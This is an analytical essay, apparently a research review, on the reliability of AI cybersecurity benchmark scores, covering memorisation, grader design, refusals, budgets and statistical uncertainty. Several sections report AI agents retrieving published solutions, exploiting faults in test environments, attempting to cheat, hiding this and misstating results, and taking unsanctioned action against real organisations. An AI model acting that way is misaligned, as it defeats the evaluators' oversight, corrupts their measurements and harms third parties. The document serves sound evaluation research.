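Zhang and colleagues emphasise that a model may have trained on the source material without showing any drop, so the absence of a drop doesn't prove that the data is clean. But if rewriting a question prevents the model from using what it has memorised, its score on the rewritten question isn't inflated much. That offers some reassurance to someone who only wants a trustworthy score, but it doesn't show whether the test material leaked.

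That reassurance is limited because the difficulty of the questions can change over time. Zhang and colleagues can't explain why scores on their rewritten problems rose after the cutoffs, but suggest that recent papers may have produced easier questions. If the other questions had become easier by enough to raise scores two points, that would have hidden a memory effect of the same size. The only way to separate the two effects is to compare several models with different cutoffs on the same cases. Cases from an easy month should be easy for every model, whereas a memory effect should shift with each model's cutoff. The security suites currently have too few recent cases for this comparison to work well.

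### Looking up the answer during the test

Looking up an answer is easier to observe than remembering it, because the agent leaves a record of what it did. CAISI used a language model to search the records of its own past evaluations and had people confirm every success it reported. On Cybench's capture-the-flag puzzles, it found three cases of GPT-5 solving a puzzle with help from a published solution, one case of o3 doing so, and none among the other models. Agents had also found one Cybench solution without using the internet, because someone had accidentally left it in a configuration file they could read.

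Even four cases can affect a score, because each puzzle in a suite of 40 is worth 2.5 percentage points. GPT-5 and o3 were among the more capable models in the comparison, and GPT-5 found answers more often than its predecessor did. If better agents are also better at finding published solutions, retrieval will inflate the top scores most, and a ranking could exaggerate progress. CAISI's counts are too small to establish this trend, and it did not run every model the same number of times.

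Security researchers read documentation and old bug reports, and an agent in ordinary use may do the same, so looking something up isn't always cheating. CAISI's criterion is whether the information would be available in the situation that the test imitates. By that standard, an agent may read the patch when the task imitates a one-day setting, as level 3 of CyberGym does, but not when it imitates the discovery of an unknown flaw, because nobody would have written the patch yet.

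### Faults in the test environment

Some agents succeed without knowing or finding the answer. An automatic grader checks for a particular effect, and an agent may produce that effect without exploiting the intended flaw. CAISI found this on several tasks in its private version of CVE-Bench, and a few tasks had weaknesses that more than one model used. This is largely the fault of the tasks. A later version of CVE-Bench closes several such loopholes.

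NIST, which includes CAISI, explains that agents are especially prone to this because they can write and run code, which lets them interact with their surroundings in ways the test's designers never considered, whereas a model that only answers questions can do little else.

Successes of this kind seem to have been fairly rare in CAISI's records, while attempts were much more common. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in 2026 that every model it had tested for such behaviour in cyber evaluations attempted to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, there were five such models, from OpenAI and Anthropic. An attempt doesn't raise a score unless it works, so this finding is better evidence of the need for safeguards than of how inaccurate published scores are.

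We can't rely on agents to report this behaviour, because AISI found that models often didn't mention it in their written reasoning and did not reliably admit it when asked. Shi and colleagues read 200 records of Opus 4.5 working on CyberGym-E2E and saw a milder form of the same problem, in which the agent claimed that its patch worked without checking it. Their grader ignores such claims and prevents agents from editing the developers' tests and the scripts that run them.

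### Must a benchmark withstand the agent?

Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues argue in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (May 2026) that these mistakes are part of a wider pattern.

1. A security benchmark measures how well an agent finds and exploits weaknesses in software.
2. The benchmark is itself software, with containers, settings and a grader that may have weaknesses of their own.
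3. An agent that is good at the task is therefore also good at attacking the benchmark, and attacking the benchmark may be easier than solving the task.
4. So the test environment has to be more secure than the programs inside it.

The third step makes security different from other fields. An agent can game a translation test without showing any skill at translation, but an agent that breaks into a security test has shown some of the skill being tested, although on the wrong target. Abdelnabi and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary suite in which the programs are hard to attack but the host computer is not. An agent could get full marks by attacking the host, without ever reading the programs.

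They distinguish inner protections, which depend on the agent's inclination to behave as intended, from outer protections, which work regardless of that inclination. An instruction not to cheat is an inner protection, while keeping the answers on a separate machine is an outer one. They claim that current benchmarks rely almost entirely on inner protections.

That claim seems too strong as a description of the field. CyberGym-E2E's locked test files and BB Arena's requirement for two independent kinds of proof are both outer protections. The best evidence Abdelnabi and colleagues cite is an audit in which agents exploited every task on some popular benchmarks, but at least some of those agents had instructions to look for weaknesses. The audit shows that agents could get high scores by cheating, not that the published scores came from cheating, and CAISI's records suggest that most did not.

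I think a weaker form of the conclusion still holds. Cheating must either take the agent more effort than an honest solution or be visible afterwards, but the environment doesn't have to be harder to break than every target.

Abdelnabi and colleagues propose spending money on an agent that deliberately tries to cheat. If it can't compromise the benchmark for, say, $10,000, and agents that don't cheat solve the tasks for less, the scores probably reflect ability. They don't present this as a guarantee, and the test would need repeating with each stronger model.

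A benchmark score can also be misleading without any cheating. An agent often writes its own test programs as it works, and these may contain bugs. If one of them crashes and the grader accepts any crash, the agent gets credit for a flaw it created. CyberGym avoids this by running the submitted input on its own copies of the target.

### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | What it guards against | Main cost or gap |
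|---|---|---|
| Cases newer than the cutoff | Memory | There are few of them, and each new model makes more of them old |
| Unpublished flaws | Memory and retrieval | Experts have to create them, and outsiders can't check them |
| Regular refreshes | Memory, and tuning to old cases | Scores from different editions aren't comparable |
| Offline test environments | Retrieval from the web | Agents lose resources that they would have in ordinary work |
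| Hidden marker values | Nothing directly, but they reveal some leaks | A leak that doesn't include the marker leaves no trace |

Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) uses OSS-Fuzz flaws from after the period that CyberGym covers and tests agents in an offline environment. In one track, agents must crash a program without a description of the flaw. In the other, they receive the crashing input and the crash report and must write a patch, which the grader compares with the maintainers' version on hidden inputs.

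This rule makes the cases newer than CyberGym, but not necessarily newer than each model's training cutoff. A flaw from the summer of 2025 was too recent to be in GPT-4.1's training data, but a model released in late 2026 may well have trained on its fix. The rule therefore protects less against memorisation with each generation of models, unless Vals AI keeps adding new cases.

For version 1.1, Vals AI reran the benchmark with no internet access and a hardened grader. It kept all 60 tasks in the crash track, but only the 56 patch tasks that it could grade reliably under the new conditions. It warns that the scores are not comparable with those of the first version, so anyone following a model's progress has to start again. Comparing the two versions also doesn't reveal how much retrieval or faulty grading affected the earlier scores, because the environment, the grader and the set of patch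 tasks all changed together.

An offline suite must supply the software agents need in advance, or they will fail for reasons unrelated to security. CAISI had allowed internet access on one coding suite so that agents could install the software their tasks required. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an agent installs a missing tool halfway through a task. However, internet access carries risks beyond leaked answers. In AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in a cyber evaluation with internet access took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

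Agents can't remember or look up the answer when the flaws are unpublished, which is why BB Arena uses private targets. But it is hard to produce enough unpublished flaws. For *PentestEval*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had five experts build 12 vulnerable systems for simulated break-ins, and these include only one zero-day. A single zero-day can show that an agent is able to succeed without published help, but it isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

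Marker values take much less work. A benchmark's makers put a unique random string into their files, and if a model can later reproduce the string, its training data probably included those files. Abdelnabi and colleagues want to use markers during the test as well, in places an agent has no legitimate reason to read. But a marker can only help detect the use of the benchmark's own files. The original bug reports and patches for CyberGym's flaws were public before the suite existed, and they contain no marker.

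Markers therefore work best alongside a review of what the agent did. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends reading the records of each evaluation, and Abdelnabi and colleagues would add monitoring, from outside the agent's environment, of the files it opens and the information it brings in. Such reviews can show that an agent looked up the answer or exploited a fault in the evaluation, but they are much less useful for detecting memory, because an agent that recalls a patch may open the right file first, as a skilled researcher might.

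Regularly updating the tasks is the most promising way to keep agents from scoring well by remembering answers. Abdelnabi and colleagues compare a good security benchmark to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes as people's purchases do. They suggest keeping a stable set of tasks for comparisons over time and adding a changing set based on recently disclosed vulnerabilities. Agents could generate the new tasks, but the model that writes them may miss the same kinds of vulnerabilities as the model being tested.

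The supply of suitable flaws limits how well this can work. An 80 percent chance of detecting a drop like GPT-4.1's, from 9.7 to 5.6 percent, would require roughly 450 newer cases. Wang and colleagues' 139 recent cases span about nine months of OSS-Fuzz records, so at that rate 450 would take more than two years to accumulate. By then, most would predate the cutoffs of the models developers wanted to test.

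## What does a single score add together?

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.3 percent on CyberGym-E2E when Shi and colleagues gave it the PoC and the crash report and asked only for a patch. When it had to find a flaw itself and then repair it, it scored 19.2 percent if any flaw counted and 7.6 percent if only the ground-truth vulnerability did. All three scores come from the same 615 flaws, with the same harness and the same limits on time and money. Without the cost limit, the 19.2 percent score rises to 34.1 percent.

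The people running a benchmark decide how much help the agent gets, what counts as a pass, how long the agent can try and how to handle refusals. Any of these decisions can change a score by more than the difference between two competing models.

### Help and stages

Giving GPT-4.1 a description of the flaw raised its success rate on CyberGym from 3.5 to 9.4 percent. Wang and colleagues report that adding the crash report and the patch raised it much further.

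The amount of help agents get also affects whether a benchmark separates them. BountyBench, by Zhang, Ji and colleagues, contains 40 flaws in 25 systems for which companies had paid bug bounties. An agent gets no information about the flaw, its CWE type, the type and the report's title, or the whole report. Many of the five agents tied when they had no information or only the type, and more information separated them. Zhang and colleagues expect this to reverse as agents improve, because most will eventually succeed with the full report. CyberGym's main setting is already close to that point, with GLM-5.3 passing 85.3 percent of the tasks.

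The stage at which a suite declares success matters just as much. These are the percentages for three models on CyberGym-E2E, each in its developer's own harness, with at most $10 and 90 minutes per task:

| Model | Patch only, PoC given | Found a crash (S1) | Found and repaired a flaw (S3) | Repaired the ground-truth flaw (S4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.3 | 24.9 | 19.2 | 7.6 |
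| GPT-5.2-Codex | 58.5 | 30.2 | 20.7 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.6 | 29.6 | 22.6 | 5.0 |

Each model comes first in at least one column. Some gaps are tiny (0.6 points at S1 is about four tasks). Opus 4.5 leads GPT-5.2-Codex by 24 points at patching, which is far too large a gap to be luck. That lead disappears when the agents have to find the flaw themselves.

Shi and colleagues conclude that discovery is the bottleneck. That seems even truer of the newer models they tested on the expanded suite of 920 tasks. GPT-5.4 found a crash on 67.9 percent of the tasks and produced a working patch on 65.9 percent, so about 97 percent of its crashes led to a working patch, compared with 77 percent for Opus 4.5. For a model like GPT-5.4, the end-to-end score almost entirely measures whether it can make the program crash.

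The S3 score doesn't measure whether the agent can find a particular flaw, though. GPT-5.4 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 22 points at S3 but by less than 2 at S4, so it found many more flaws but hardly any more of the recorded ones. A maintainer would be happy with any real flaw, as long as it was a different one each time. Brumley (2026) warns in *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities* that when every crash earns the same reward, an agent can keep collecting it for the easiest flaw in the program.

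ExploitGym shows the same effect in attacks. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview captured the flag on 226 tasks within two hours, but used the intended flaw on only 157 of them. For the older Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 36 and 15. Mythos therefore captured the flag on about six times as many tasks as Opus 4.6, but on about ten times as many when only captures that used the intended flaw are counted.

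### Budget, effort and harness

Shi and colleagues also varied the cost limit. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which each agent found and repaired a flaw.

| Model | $1 per task | $2 per task | $5 per task | $10 per task | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.7 | 11.9 | 17.4 | 22.6 | not run |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 4.4 | 8.1 | 14.5 | 20.7 | not run |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 11.0 | 19.2 | 34.1 |
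| Sonnet 4.5 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 10.4 | 10.6 | not run |

Opus 4.5 ranks last with a $1 spending limit and still only third with a $10 limit, which cut off more than half of its runs. Its price per token was much higher than the others', so its score at $10 partly reflects Anthropic's pricing. A spending cap also lowered the score of its successor, Opus 4.6, which rose from 37.9 to 62.6 percent on the larger suite when Shi and colleagues lifted the cap. That put it about three points behind GPT-5.4 instead of 28.

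With no cost limit, Opus 4.5 solved 13.9 percent of the tasks in 30 minutes, 23.2 percent in 60 and 34.1 percent in 90. The last half hour helped slightly more than the one before, which doesn't fit the paper's claim that extra time brings diminishing returns, and there is no sign that 34.1 percent was the model's limit.

A cost limit penalises expensive models, and a time limit penalises models whose provider is slow that day. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) therefore limits each attempt to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking plus one use of a tool. This removes prices and waiting times from the score, but it favours models that get more done in a turn. The amount of text produced per turn varied about threefold between models. An attempt cost $204 on average for Mythos, $51 for GPT-5.5 and $0.77 for MiniMax M2.7. I don't think any of these limits is neutral, so a report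 should state which one applied and how many runs it ended.

Many models also have a setting for how much they reason before acting. On a 300-flaw subset of CyberGym, GPT-5 solved 7.7 percent at the lowest setting and 22.0 percent at a high one, while Claude Sonnet 4 gained only slightly from its thinking mode. According to a footnote in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, its published scores are the maximum at any effort setting. This is a reasonable way to show what a model can do, but choosing the best of several settings can slightly inflate the score by chance, as choosing the best of several harnesses does.

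The harness can matter as much as the budget. With the same limits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 10.6 percent of the CyberGym-E2E tasks in Claude Code and 5.4 percent in OpenHands. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to how the harnesses read code. OpenHands tended to load whole files into the model's context (the text it can process at once), which used up both the context and the money, while Claude Code searched for the relevant lines. The gap was proportionally much smaller when the agent already had the PoC (77.4 against 68.9 percent), presumably because it had less code to search.

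Some harness effects come from how a model interacts with the harness rather than from its skill. OpenAI's o4-mini solved only about 2.5 percent of CyberGym, and Wang and colleagues found that it often stopped to ask for confirmation when there was no user to answer. Lee and Brumley tried to fix such early stops with automatic reminders, which told the agent to keep going, submit what it had or wrap up. With the reminders, GPT-5.5 reached the middle level of their scale on 22 flaws instead of 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 16 to 8, partly because failed calls to its provider roughly tripled. Using one harness for every model is therefore less fair than it sounds, since the same instruction can help one model and hinder another.

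### Refusals

Vals AI's CyberBench counts a refusal as a failure. Its table of November 5, 2026 has 48 entries, two of them for Claude Opus 5.5. The one labelled "CVP" scored 74.58 percent and ranks 9th, while the unlabelled one scored 55.36 percent and ranks 40th. The label presumably refers to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which lets the company block more suspicious requests without cutting off defenders. The unlabelled entry is 20 points behind Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from the same company.

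The published totals fit a plain average of the success rates on CyberBench's 60 crash tasks and 56 patch tasks. An agent that solved 15 crash tasks and 48 patch tasks would score 55.36 percent, and one that solved 37 and 49 would score 74.58 percent. Other combinations give the same totals, so these counts are not certain. If these counts are right, the two entries were about equally good at patching, and nearly all of the gap comes from crash tasks, the kind a safeguard would be likely to block.

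GPT-6 Astra ranks 45th with 41.07 percent, although OpenAI reports that the model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench without its production safeguards. OpenAI says the released version will help with patching but will refuse to create proof-of-concept exploits. Such refusals probably explain the low score. Astra took only about four minutes per task, less than nearly every other entry, and an agent that solved none of the 60 crash tasks and 46 of the 56 patch tasks would score exactly 41.07 percent. But solving 15 crash tasks and 32 patch tasks would give the same score, so only the refusal count for that run can settle the question.

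A blocked request sometimes goes to a different model instead of ending in a refusal, and that model's answer then counts toward the score of the model being tested. Vals AI marks these results and can recalculate the score with the affected tasks counted as failures.

How refusals should be scored depends on what the reader wants to know. For a company with ordinary access, a refusal is a failure, because the company can't use an ability that the provider blocks. Someone assessing the danger of a stolen or unrestricted copy needs the score without safeguards. BB Arena leaves out models that refuse too often, which doesn't fully suit either reader. Even a modest refusal rate can distort a comparison. In BountyBench, OpenAI's Codex CLI refused 11.2 percent of the time, while the other four agents never refused.

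### How deep a success goes

Most suites in this field record a pass or a fail. ExploitBench instead records how far an agent gets with each of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Lee and Brumley defined 16 automatic yes-or-no checks and grouped them into five levels. The agent receives the developers' patch from the start. This table gives the number of flaws on which each model reached a level at least once in three attempts, without reminders:

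| Level | What the checks establish | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached | The faulty code runs | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| Triggered | The flaw has an observable effect | 37 | 27 | 23 | 16 |
| Limited control | The agent has some control inside V8's protective boundary | 35 | 13 | 16 | 0 |
| Wider control | The agent has some control outside that boundary | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
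| Full control | The agent runs code of its own choosing | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Scores from a suite that stopped at the second level would be 90 percent for Mythos and 56 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These scores would be correct, but they wouldn't show that Mythos went on to achieve full control on 18 flaws and Gemini on none. Nearly every model reaches the first level, because the patch shows where the faulty code is. Many patches also come with a test that exercises the flaw, which gives models part of the answer to the second level.

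Brumley's talk gives higher figures than the paper he co-wrote. In the talk, Mythos triggered 39 of the 41 flaws and gained full control on 30, while Gemini and Kimi triggered roughly half and gained full control on none. The talk and the paper show the same broad pattern, but the figures for GPT-5.5 are hard to reconcile. The talk reports that it gained full control on 68 percent of the flaws, which would be about 28. The companion article from Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley is chief AI and science officer, gives a figure of two. The paper reports none in the main setting and one when GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's Codex harness. The page that accompanies the talk acknowledges the conflict with the article but doesn't explain it. The paper's figures deserve more weight because it describes how each arose.

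Even for Mythos, the score depends on whether it gets reminders and whether the runs are combined. It gained full control on 18 flaws without reminders and 16 with them, and Cheng and colleagues count 21 when they combine the two sets of runs.

Averaging can hide the differences that the levels are meant to show. Epoch AI, which republishes ExploitBench results, plots the average share of the 16 checks that a model passes. Five of the checks belong to the lowest two levels, so a model that triggered every flaw in every detectable way but never gained any control would score 31 percent. A model that passed all 16 checks on 13 flaws and none on the other 28 would score 32 percent. On the public leaderboard in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*, Mythos averaged 9.90 checks and GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51. Mythos's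 average was less than twice GPT-5.5's, but Mythos had gained full control on 21 flaws and GPT-5.5 on two.

These results date from the spring, and Astra has since reached the maximum score. OpenAI was concerned that exposure to old flaws had affected scores, so it also built a new version of the benchmark using flaws from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0 percent on the new version, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5 percent, down from 78.5 percent on the original. Memory of the old flaws may explain some of GPT-5.6 Sol's drop, but the newer flaws may also be harder, and the percentages are comparable only if both versions count the same level of success.

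Agents that fail at different stages can also get the same score. Underhill (2026), in *BSides 2026*, reports on research in which Tarun Koyalwar read the full records of agents attacking 54 web applications. Many of the failed agents had identified the right weakness, sometimes including its CVE identifier, but then sent a malformed request or attacked the wrong machine. They scored zero, the same as an agent that made no progress. Other agents got full marks by using login details left exposed in the test environment.

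### Once in several tries, or every time

Agents make random choices, so two attempts at the same task can end differently. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks four times. Agent A always solves the same 50 tasks and never solves the rest. Agent B has a 50% chance of solving each task on every attempt.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average for a single attempt | 50 | 50 |
| Solved at least once in four attempts | 50 | about 94 |
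| Solved in all four attempts | 50 | about 6 |

Real agents fall somewhere between these two. On SRE-Bench, the reverse-engineering suite, Astra solved 88.0 percent of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2 percent within four. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 55.9 to 68.7 percent. If GPT-5.6 Sol were equally likely to solve every task, four attempts would have brought it to about 96 percent. It must have failed many tasks on all four attempts, which makes it more like Agent A.

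ExploitBench applies a strict rule within each attempt and a generous one across attempts. An input passes a check for control only if it works in three reruns with different random settings, but a model gets credit for a flaw if any one of its three attempts succeeds. Mythos gained full control on 18 of the 41 flaws. On those 18, the median was two successful attempts out of three, so a single attempt would probably have succeeded on about 12.

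Whether one success is enough depends on how the agent is used. Someone looking for flaws can run an agent several times and use the oracle to discard the failures, provided the cost includes every attempt. For Mythos, three attempts cost about $612 per flaw. A maintainer who wanted to merge patches without reading them would need an agent that writes a correct patch every time.

Combining the results of different agents also adds attempts. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in four harnesses and found that 18.4 percent of the tasks were solved by at least one of them, nearly double the best individual result. They take this as evidence that the harnesses have complementary strengths. They may be right, but four runs of one harness would also have solved more tasks than one run, and they don't report that comparison. The same caution applies to Koyalwar's result that open-weight models together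 solved 52 of his 54 targets and closed models 48, because the larger group of models gets more tries.

A second attempt helps even more when the agent learns why it failed the first time. Shi and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 a summary of each failed run and an explanation of why it had failed the grading, and its success rate rose from 34.1 to 41.2 percent. They credit the feedback, since tasks that failed once overwhelmingly failed again without it. They give no figure for those unaided retries, so it is hard to tell how much of the seven-point gain came from the feedback. An agent searching for an unknown flaw would also have no grader to explain its mistakes.

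### Counting dollars instead of tasks

A plain success rate counts a trivial flaw and a disastrous one equally. BountyBench offers the alternative of weighting each task by the reward the company paid. The awards run from $10 to $30,485, so the largest counts about 3,000 times as much as the smallest. Altogether, the agents completed patch tasks worth $47,821 but detection tasks worth $5,855, or $10,275 when they knew the flaw's CWE type. Both detection totals are smaller than the largest award, so no agent could have found that flaw.

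Scoring in dollars makes the result easier to explain to a manager and gives some weight to severity. But the score also depends on factors unrelated to the agent. For example, a rich company may pay more than a volunteer project for the same kind of flaw.

Weighting by value can also make a total depend on very few cases. Cheng and colleagues ran an updated SCONE-Bench with 12 smart contracts and counted the money that each model could have stolen, at the exchange rate on the day of the real attack. With eight attempts per contract, Mythos reached $35 million, about $15 million more than the next model. They attribute the gap largely to Mythos being the only model to succeed on all 12. With so few contracts, success on a single one can raise a model's score by millions of dollars. They do report a 90 percent interval, which they calculated by bootstrapping, or repeatedly drawing random samples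 from the results to see how much the total changes.

The balance between kinds of task is also a weighting. On BountyBench, Codex CLI patched 90 percent of the flaws and exploited 32.5 percent, while Claude Code patched 87.5 percent and exploited 57.5 percent. An equal average of the two rates would put Claude Code about 11 points ahead, but a buyer who only wanted patches would see no real difference, because Codex CLI's lead at patching is one task out of 40.

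### How much of a ranking is luck?

Wonder leads the CyberBench table with 80.36 percent, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 77.98 and Gemini 4 Argon with 77.86. The gap between first and second is about three tasks.

If the 116 tasks are a random sample from a much larger pool of similar ones, the uncertainty in a score near 80 percent is easy to estimate:

Standard error = √(0.80 × 0.20 / 116) = 0.037, or 3.7 points

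95% interval = 80 ± 1.96 × 3.7, or about 73 to 87 percent

(Averaging the two tracks separately, as CyberBench seems to do, changes this very little.)

The other model's score is uncertain too, so the margin for a difference between two models is wider, at about 11 points. Twenty-six entries are within 11 points of Wonder, the top model. By this test, the table can't establish that Wonder is better than the model in 27th place, though it is still more likely to be better than worse. The highest of 48 scores is probably due in part to good luck, as is the best score among several harnesses on a selection set, and a fresh set of tasks could easily produce a different winner.

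Suppose model A solves 93 of 116 tasks and model B solves 84, a gap of 7.8 percentage points. Comparing these scores as if the models had attempted different tasks wastes information, because both attempted the same ones. A paired comparison uses only the tasks that one model solved and the other failed.

| | Solved only by A | Solved only by B | 95% interval for the gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
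| Treated as separate samples | not used | not used | −3 to 19 |
| Paired, few disagreements | 12 | 3 | 1 to 14 |
| Paired, many disagreements | 27 | 18 | −3 to 19 |

In the paired rows, the standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n, where b and c are the numbers of tasks that only A and only B solved, and n is 116. If the models disagree on 15 tasks, A's lead is probably real, but if they disagree on 45, pairing doesn't help. A paired comparison is more precise when two models tend to fail the same tasks, which is common but not guaranteed. The agents in Wang and colleagues' 2025 experiments overlapped surprisingly little in what they solved. Outsiders can make the comparison only if the benchmark's makers publish results for each task.

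Scores on smaller suites are less certain. Mythos's 18 out of 41 on ExploitBench has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, so the drop from 18 to 16 with reminders could easily be chance. A score of zero is uncertain too. A model that would succeed on 7 percent of such flaws in the long run would have about a one-in-20 chance of failing on all 41.

These margins cover only the choice of tasks. Tasks from the same project tend to be solved or failed together, so the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. An agent's results also vary between runs, which matters when comparing two single runs. Adding tasks reduces these errors but does not correct a faulty grader. With 1,507 tasks, the sampling margin on GLM-5.3's CyberGym score is less than 2 points, but Ding and Wu's audit of which flaws the model had actually triggered lowered that score by 6.5 points.

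### What a score report has to state

A score of 19.2 percent for Opus 4.5 on CyberGym-E2E is nearly useless to a reader without the success criterion and the test conditions. Claude Opus 4.5, running in Claude Code, found and repaired some memory flaw on 118 of 615 tasks (19.2 percent, plus or minus 3 points). It had no description of the flaw and could use no more than $10 and 90 minutes per task. On 7.6 percent of the tasks, its patch also stopped the recorded crash. The cost limit ended over half of the runs.

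Any report of a score should include the following:

- the edition of the suite, the number of tasks and projects, and any tasks left out
- what the agent received, including descriptions, crash reports, patches and hints about where to look
- what counted as success, and whether a different flaw from the recorded one earned credit
- the exact model, its effort setting, the harness, and whether the provider's safeguards were on
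- the limits on money, time or turns, and the share of runs that reached them
- the number of attempts per task, and whether the score is an average, the best attempt or success every time
- the number of refusals, and of answers that came from another model
- how the parts were weighted, with a separate score for each part
- a margin of error, and the results for each task so that others can make paired comparisons

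## How are findings counted when nobody knows how many flaws exist?

Recall is the share of a program's flaws that an agent finds, so calculating it requires the total number of flaws. A reproduction task has one target flaw by design, but nobody knows the total for a whole program. An agent that reports eight real flaws may have found nearly all of them or only a tenth.

Organisers who write the test programs themselves may still not know every flaw in them. The Cyber Grand Challenge, an earlier DARPA contest for automatic hacking systems, used programs that its organisers had made. Brumley, whose team won, reports that half of these programs contained flaws their makers didn't know about, despite what he says was a $60 million investment. *Re: DARPA CGC Recap* (Stortz, 2017) quotes an older mailing-list post by Chris Eagle that gives a lower count. Eagle wrote that competitors proved flaws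 in 20 of the final's 82 programs, and that at least 5 of those (a quarter) had unintended flaws. Brumley may be including other rounds or later discoveries.

### Precision and recall for four reports

*From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), which evaluates agents that carry out simulated break-ins, defines recall and precision (the share of reports that are right) against a fixed answer key:

Precision = matched reports / all reports

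Recall = matched flaws / all flaws in the key

A real flaw that isn't in the key therefore counts as a false alarm.

Suppose the key for Seedlabel lists one flaw, the missing length check. Seedlabel also has a second flaw that nobody has noticed. Each file gives a colour number, and the program doesn't check that the number is on its list of ten colours. An agent submits four files:

1. A name of 20 letters crashes the program.
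2. A name of 300 letters crashes it through the same missing check.
3. Colour number 50 makes it read past the end of the list and crash.
4. An empty name, which the agent says is dangerous, causes no crash.

The agent found two distinct flaws and submitted one duplicate and one invalid report. Its precision depends on how the grader treats the duplicate and the unlisted flaw.

| Counting rule | Precision |
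|---|---|
| Only the first match to the original key counts | 1 of 4, or 25% |
| Each distinct real flaw counts once | 2 of 4, or 50% |
| The grader sets duplicates aside | 2 of 3, or 67% |
| Every report that shows a real flaw counts | 3 of 4, or 75% |

Recall is 100 percent under all four rules because the agent found every known flaw. If Seedlabel actually has five flaws, true recall is 40 percent.

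### An answer key that grows

Brumley proposes an open answer key. The agent submits as many proofs of concept as it likes. The grader runs each one, groups those that trigger the same flaw, and adds any new flaw to the key. Brumley would not tell the agent how many flaws to expect, or whether there are any, since a real audit may find none. Rewarding recall encourages the agent to search widely, and rewarding precision discourages guessing, but he doesn't give a complete formula for combining the two.

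One objection is that the denominator then depends on which agents took the test. If agent A finds both known flaws in Seedlabel, its recall is 100 percent. If agent B then finds the same two flaws and three others, A's recall falls to 40 percent, although A hasn't changed.

Adding newly found flaws to the answer key can change which agent leads when a suite averages recall over several programs, but not on a single program, where both agents' counts are divided by the same total. Suppose the keys for two programs list four and two flaws. Agent A finds four in the first program and one in the second, while agent B finds two in each, so both average 75 percent. A third agent then finds six more flaws in the first program, which brings that program's key to ten. A's average drops to 45 percent and B's to 60 percent, which puts B ahead.

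Researchers who evaluate search engines have the same problem. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022) explains that nobody can read every document, so people judge a pool of documents that the tested engines ranked highly and assume the rest are irrelevant. A new engine then loses points for finding good documents outside the pool. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) measured this effect on four data sets by treating the documents that only each family of engines had found as irrelevant. This put 19 pairs of engines in the wrong order, and judging the new documents whenever an engine was added corrected all 19.

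The equivalent for vulnerabilities would be to check every new finding, recalculate all earlier scores, and state which edition of the key each score used. This would make comparisons fair between the agents tested so far. It can't reveal flaws that every agent misses, so recall against an open key is at best an upper limit on true recall.

### When are two crashes the same flaw?

An open key also needs a rule for duplicates. Brumley's grader groups crashes by stack trace, which is quick but can miscount. It can count one flaw several times if that flaw crashes the program in several places, and it can count two unrelated flaws as one if both crash in the same shared copying routine.

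*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the first kind of error. Its suite, DeepBinary, tests whether agents can find flaws in 12 parts of the Windows kernel without the source code. The researchers compared the stack traces from 48 reproductions of ten known bugs, one bug at a time. The traces formed 20 groups, so counting each group as a separate flaw would have doubled the number of flaws.

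DeepBinary instead counts two reports as duplicates if one minimal fix would stop both. Its grader first reruns each proof of concept on four fresh pairs of virtual machines. A language model then uses the agent's explanation and the crash records to judge whether the report is valid and new. The grader grouped all 48 reproductions correctly and rejected all 30 test reports that paired a real crash with a wrong explanation.

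The flaw count under the one-fix rule still depends on how the developers organised their code. If Seedlabel has three copies of the faulty name reader, it needs three fixes and has three flaws. If the developers had written one shared function instead, it would have one flaw, though an attacker could do the same damage.

CyberGym's unexpected crashes show how much a raw count can shrink. Of the 759 inputs that crashed patched versions, only 35 still crashed the newest versions, mostly because later changes to the programs had stopped the crashes. The other 724 may well have triggered real flaws. Only the second drop, from 35 crashes to 9 unreported flaws, came from removing duplicates and checking root causes.

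In their introduction, Wang and colleagues give the last figure as 10, with 17 incomplete patches instead of 18. One of the incomplete patches still affected the newest version, so they may have counted a single flaw under different headings. Nine fits their overall total of 34, because the other 25 flaws came from a separate open-ended search of 431 projects.

| Source of the crashes | Crashes on the newest version | Distinct unreported flaws | Crashes per flaw |
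|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction tasks, all agents | 35 | 9 | 3.9 |
| Open-ended search, GPT-4.1 | 16 | 7 | 2.3 |
| Open-ended search, GPT-5 | 56 | 22 | 2.5 |

In the open-ended search, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 found four of the same flaws. GPT-5 produced 3.5 times as many crashes as GPT-4.1 and found 3.1 times as many distinct flaws, so crash counts overstated the number of flaws each model found but gave roughly the right ratio between them. Crash counts won't give the right ratio if one agent keeps returning to the same easy flaw.

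### The Conduit study

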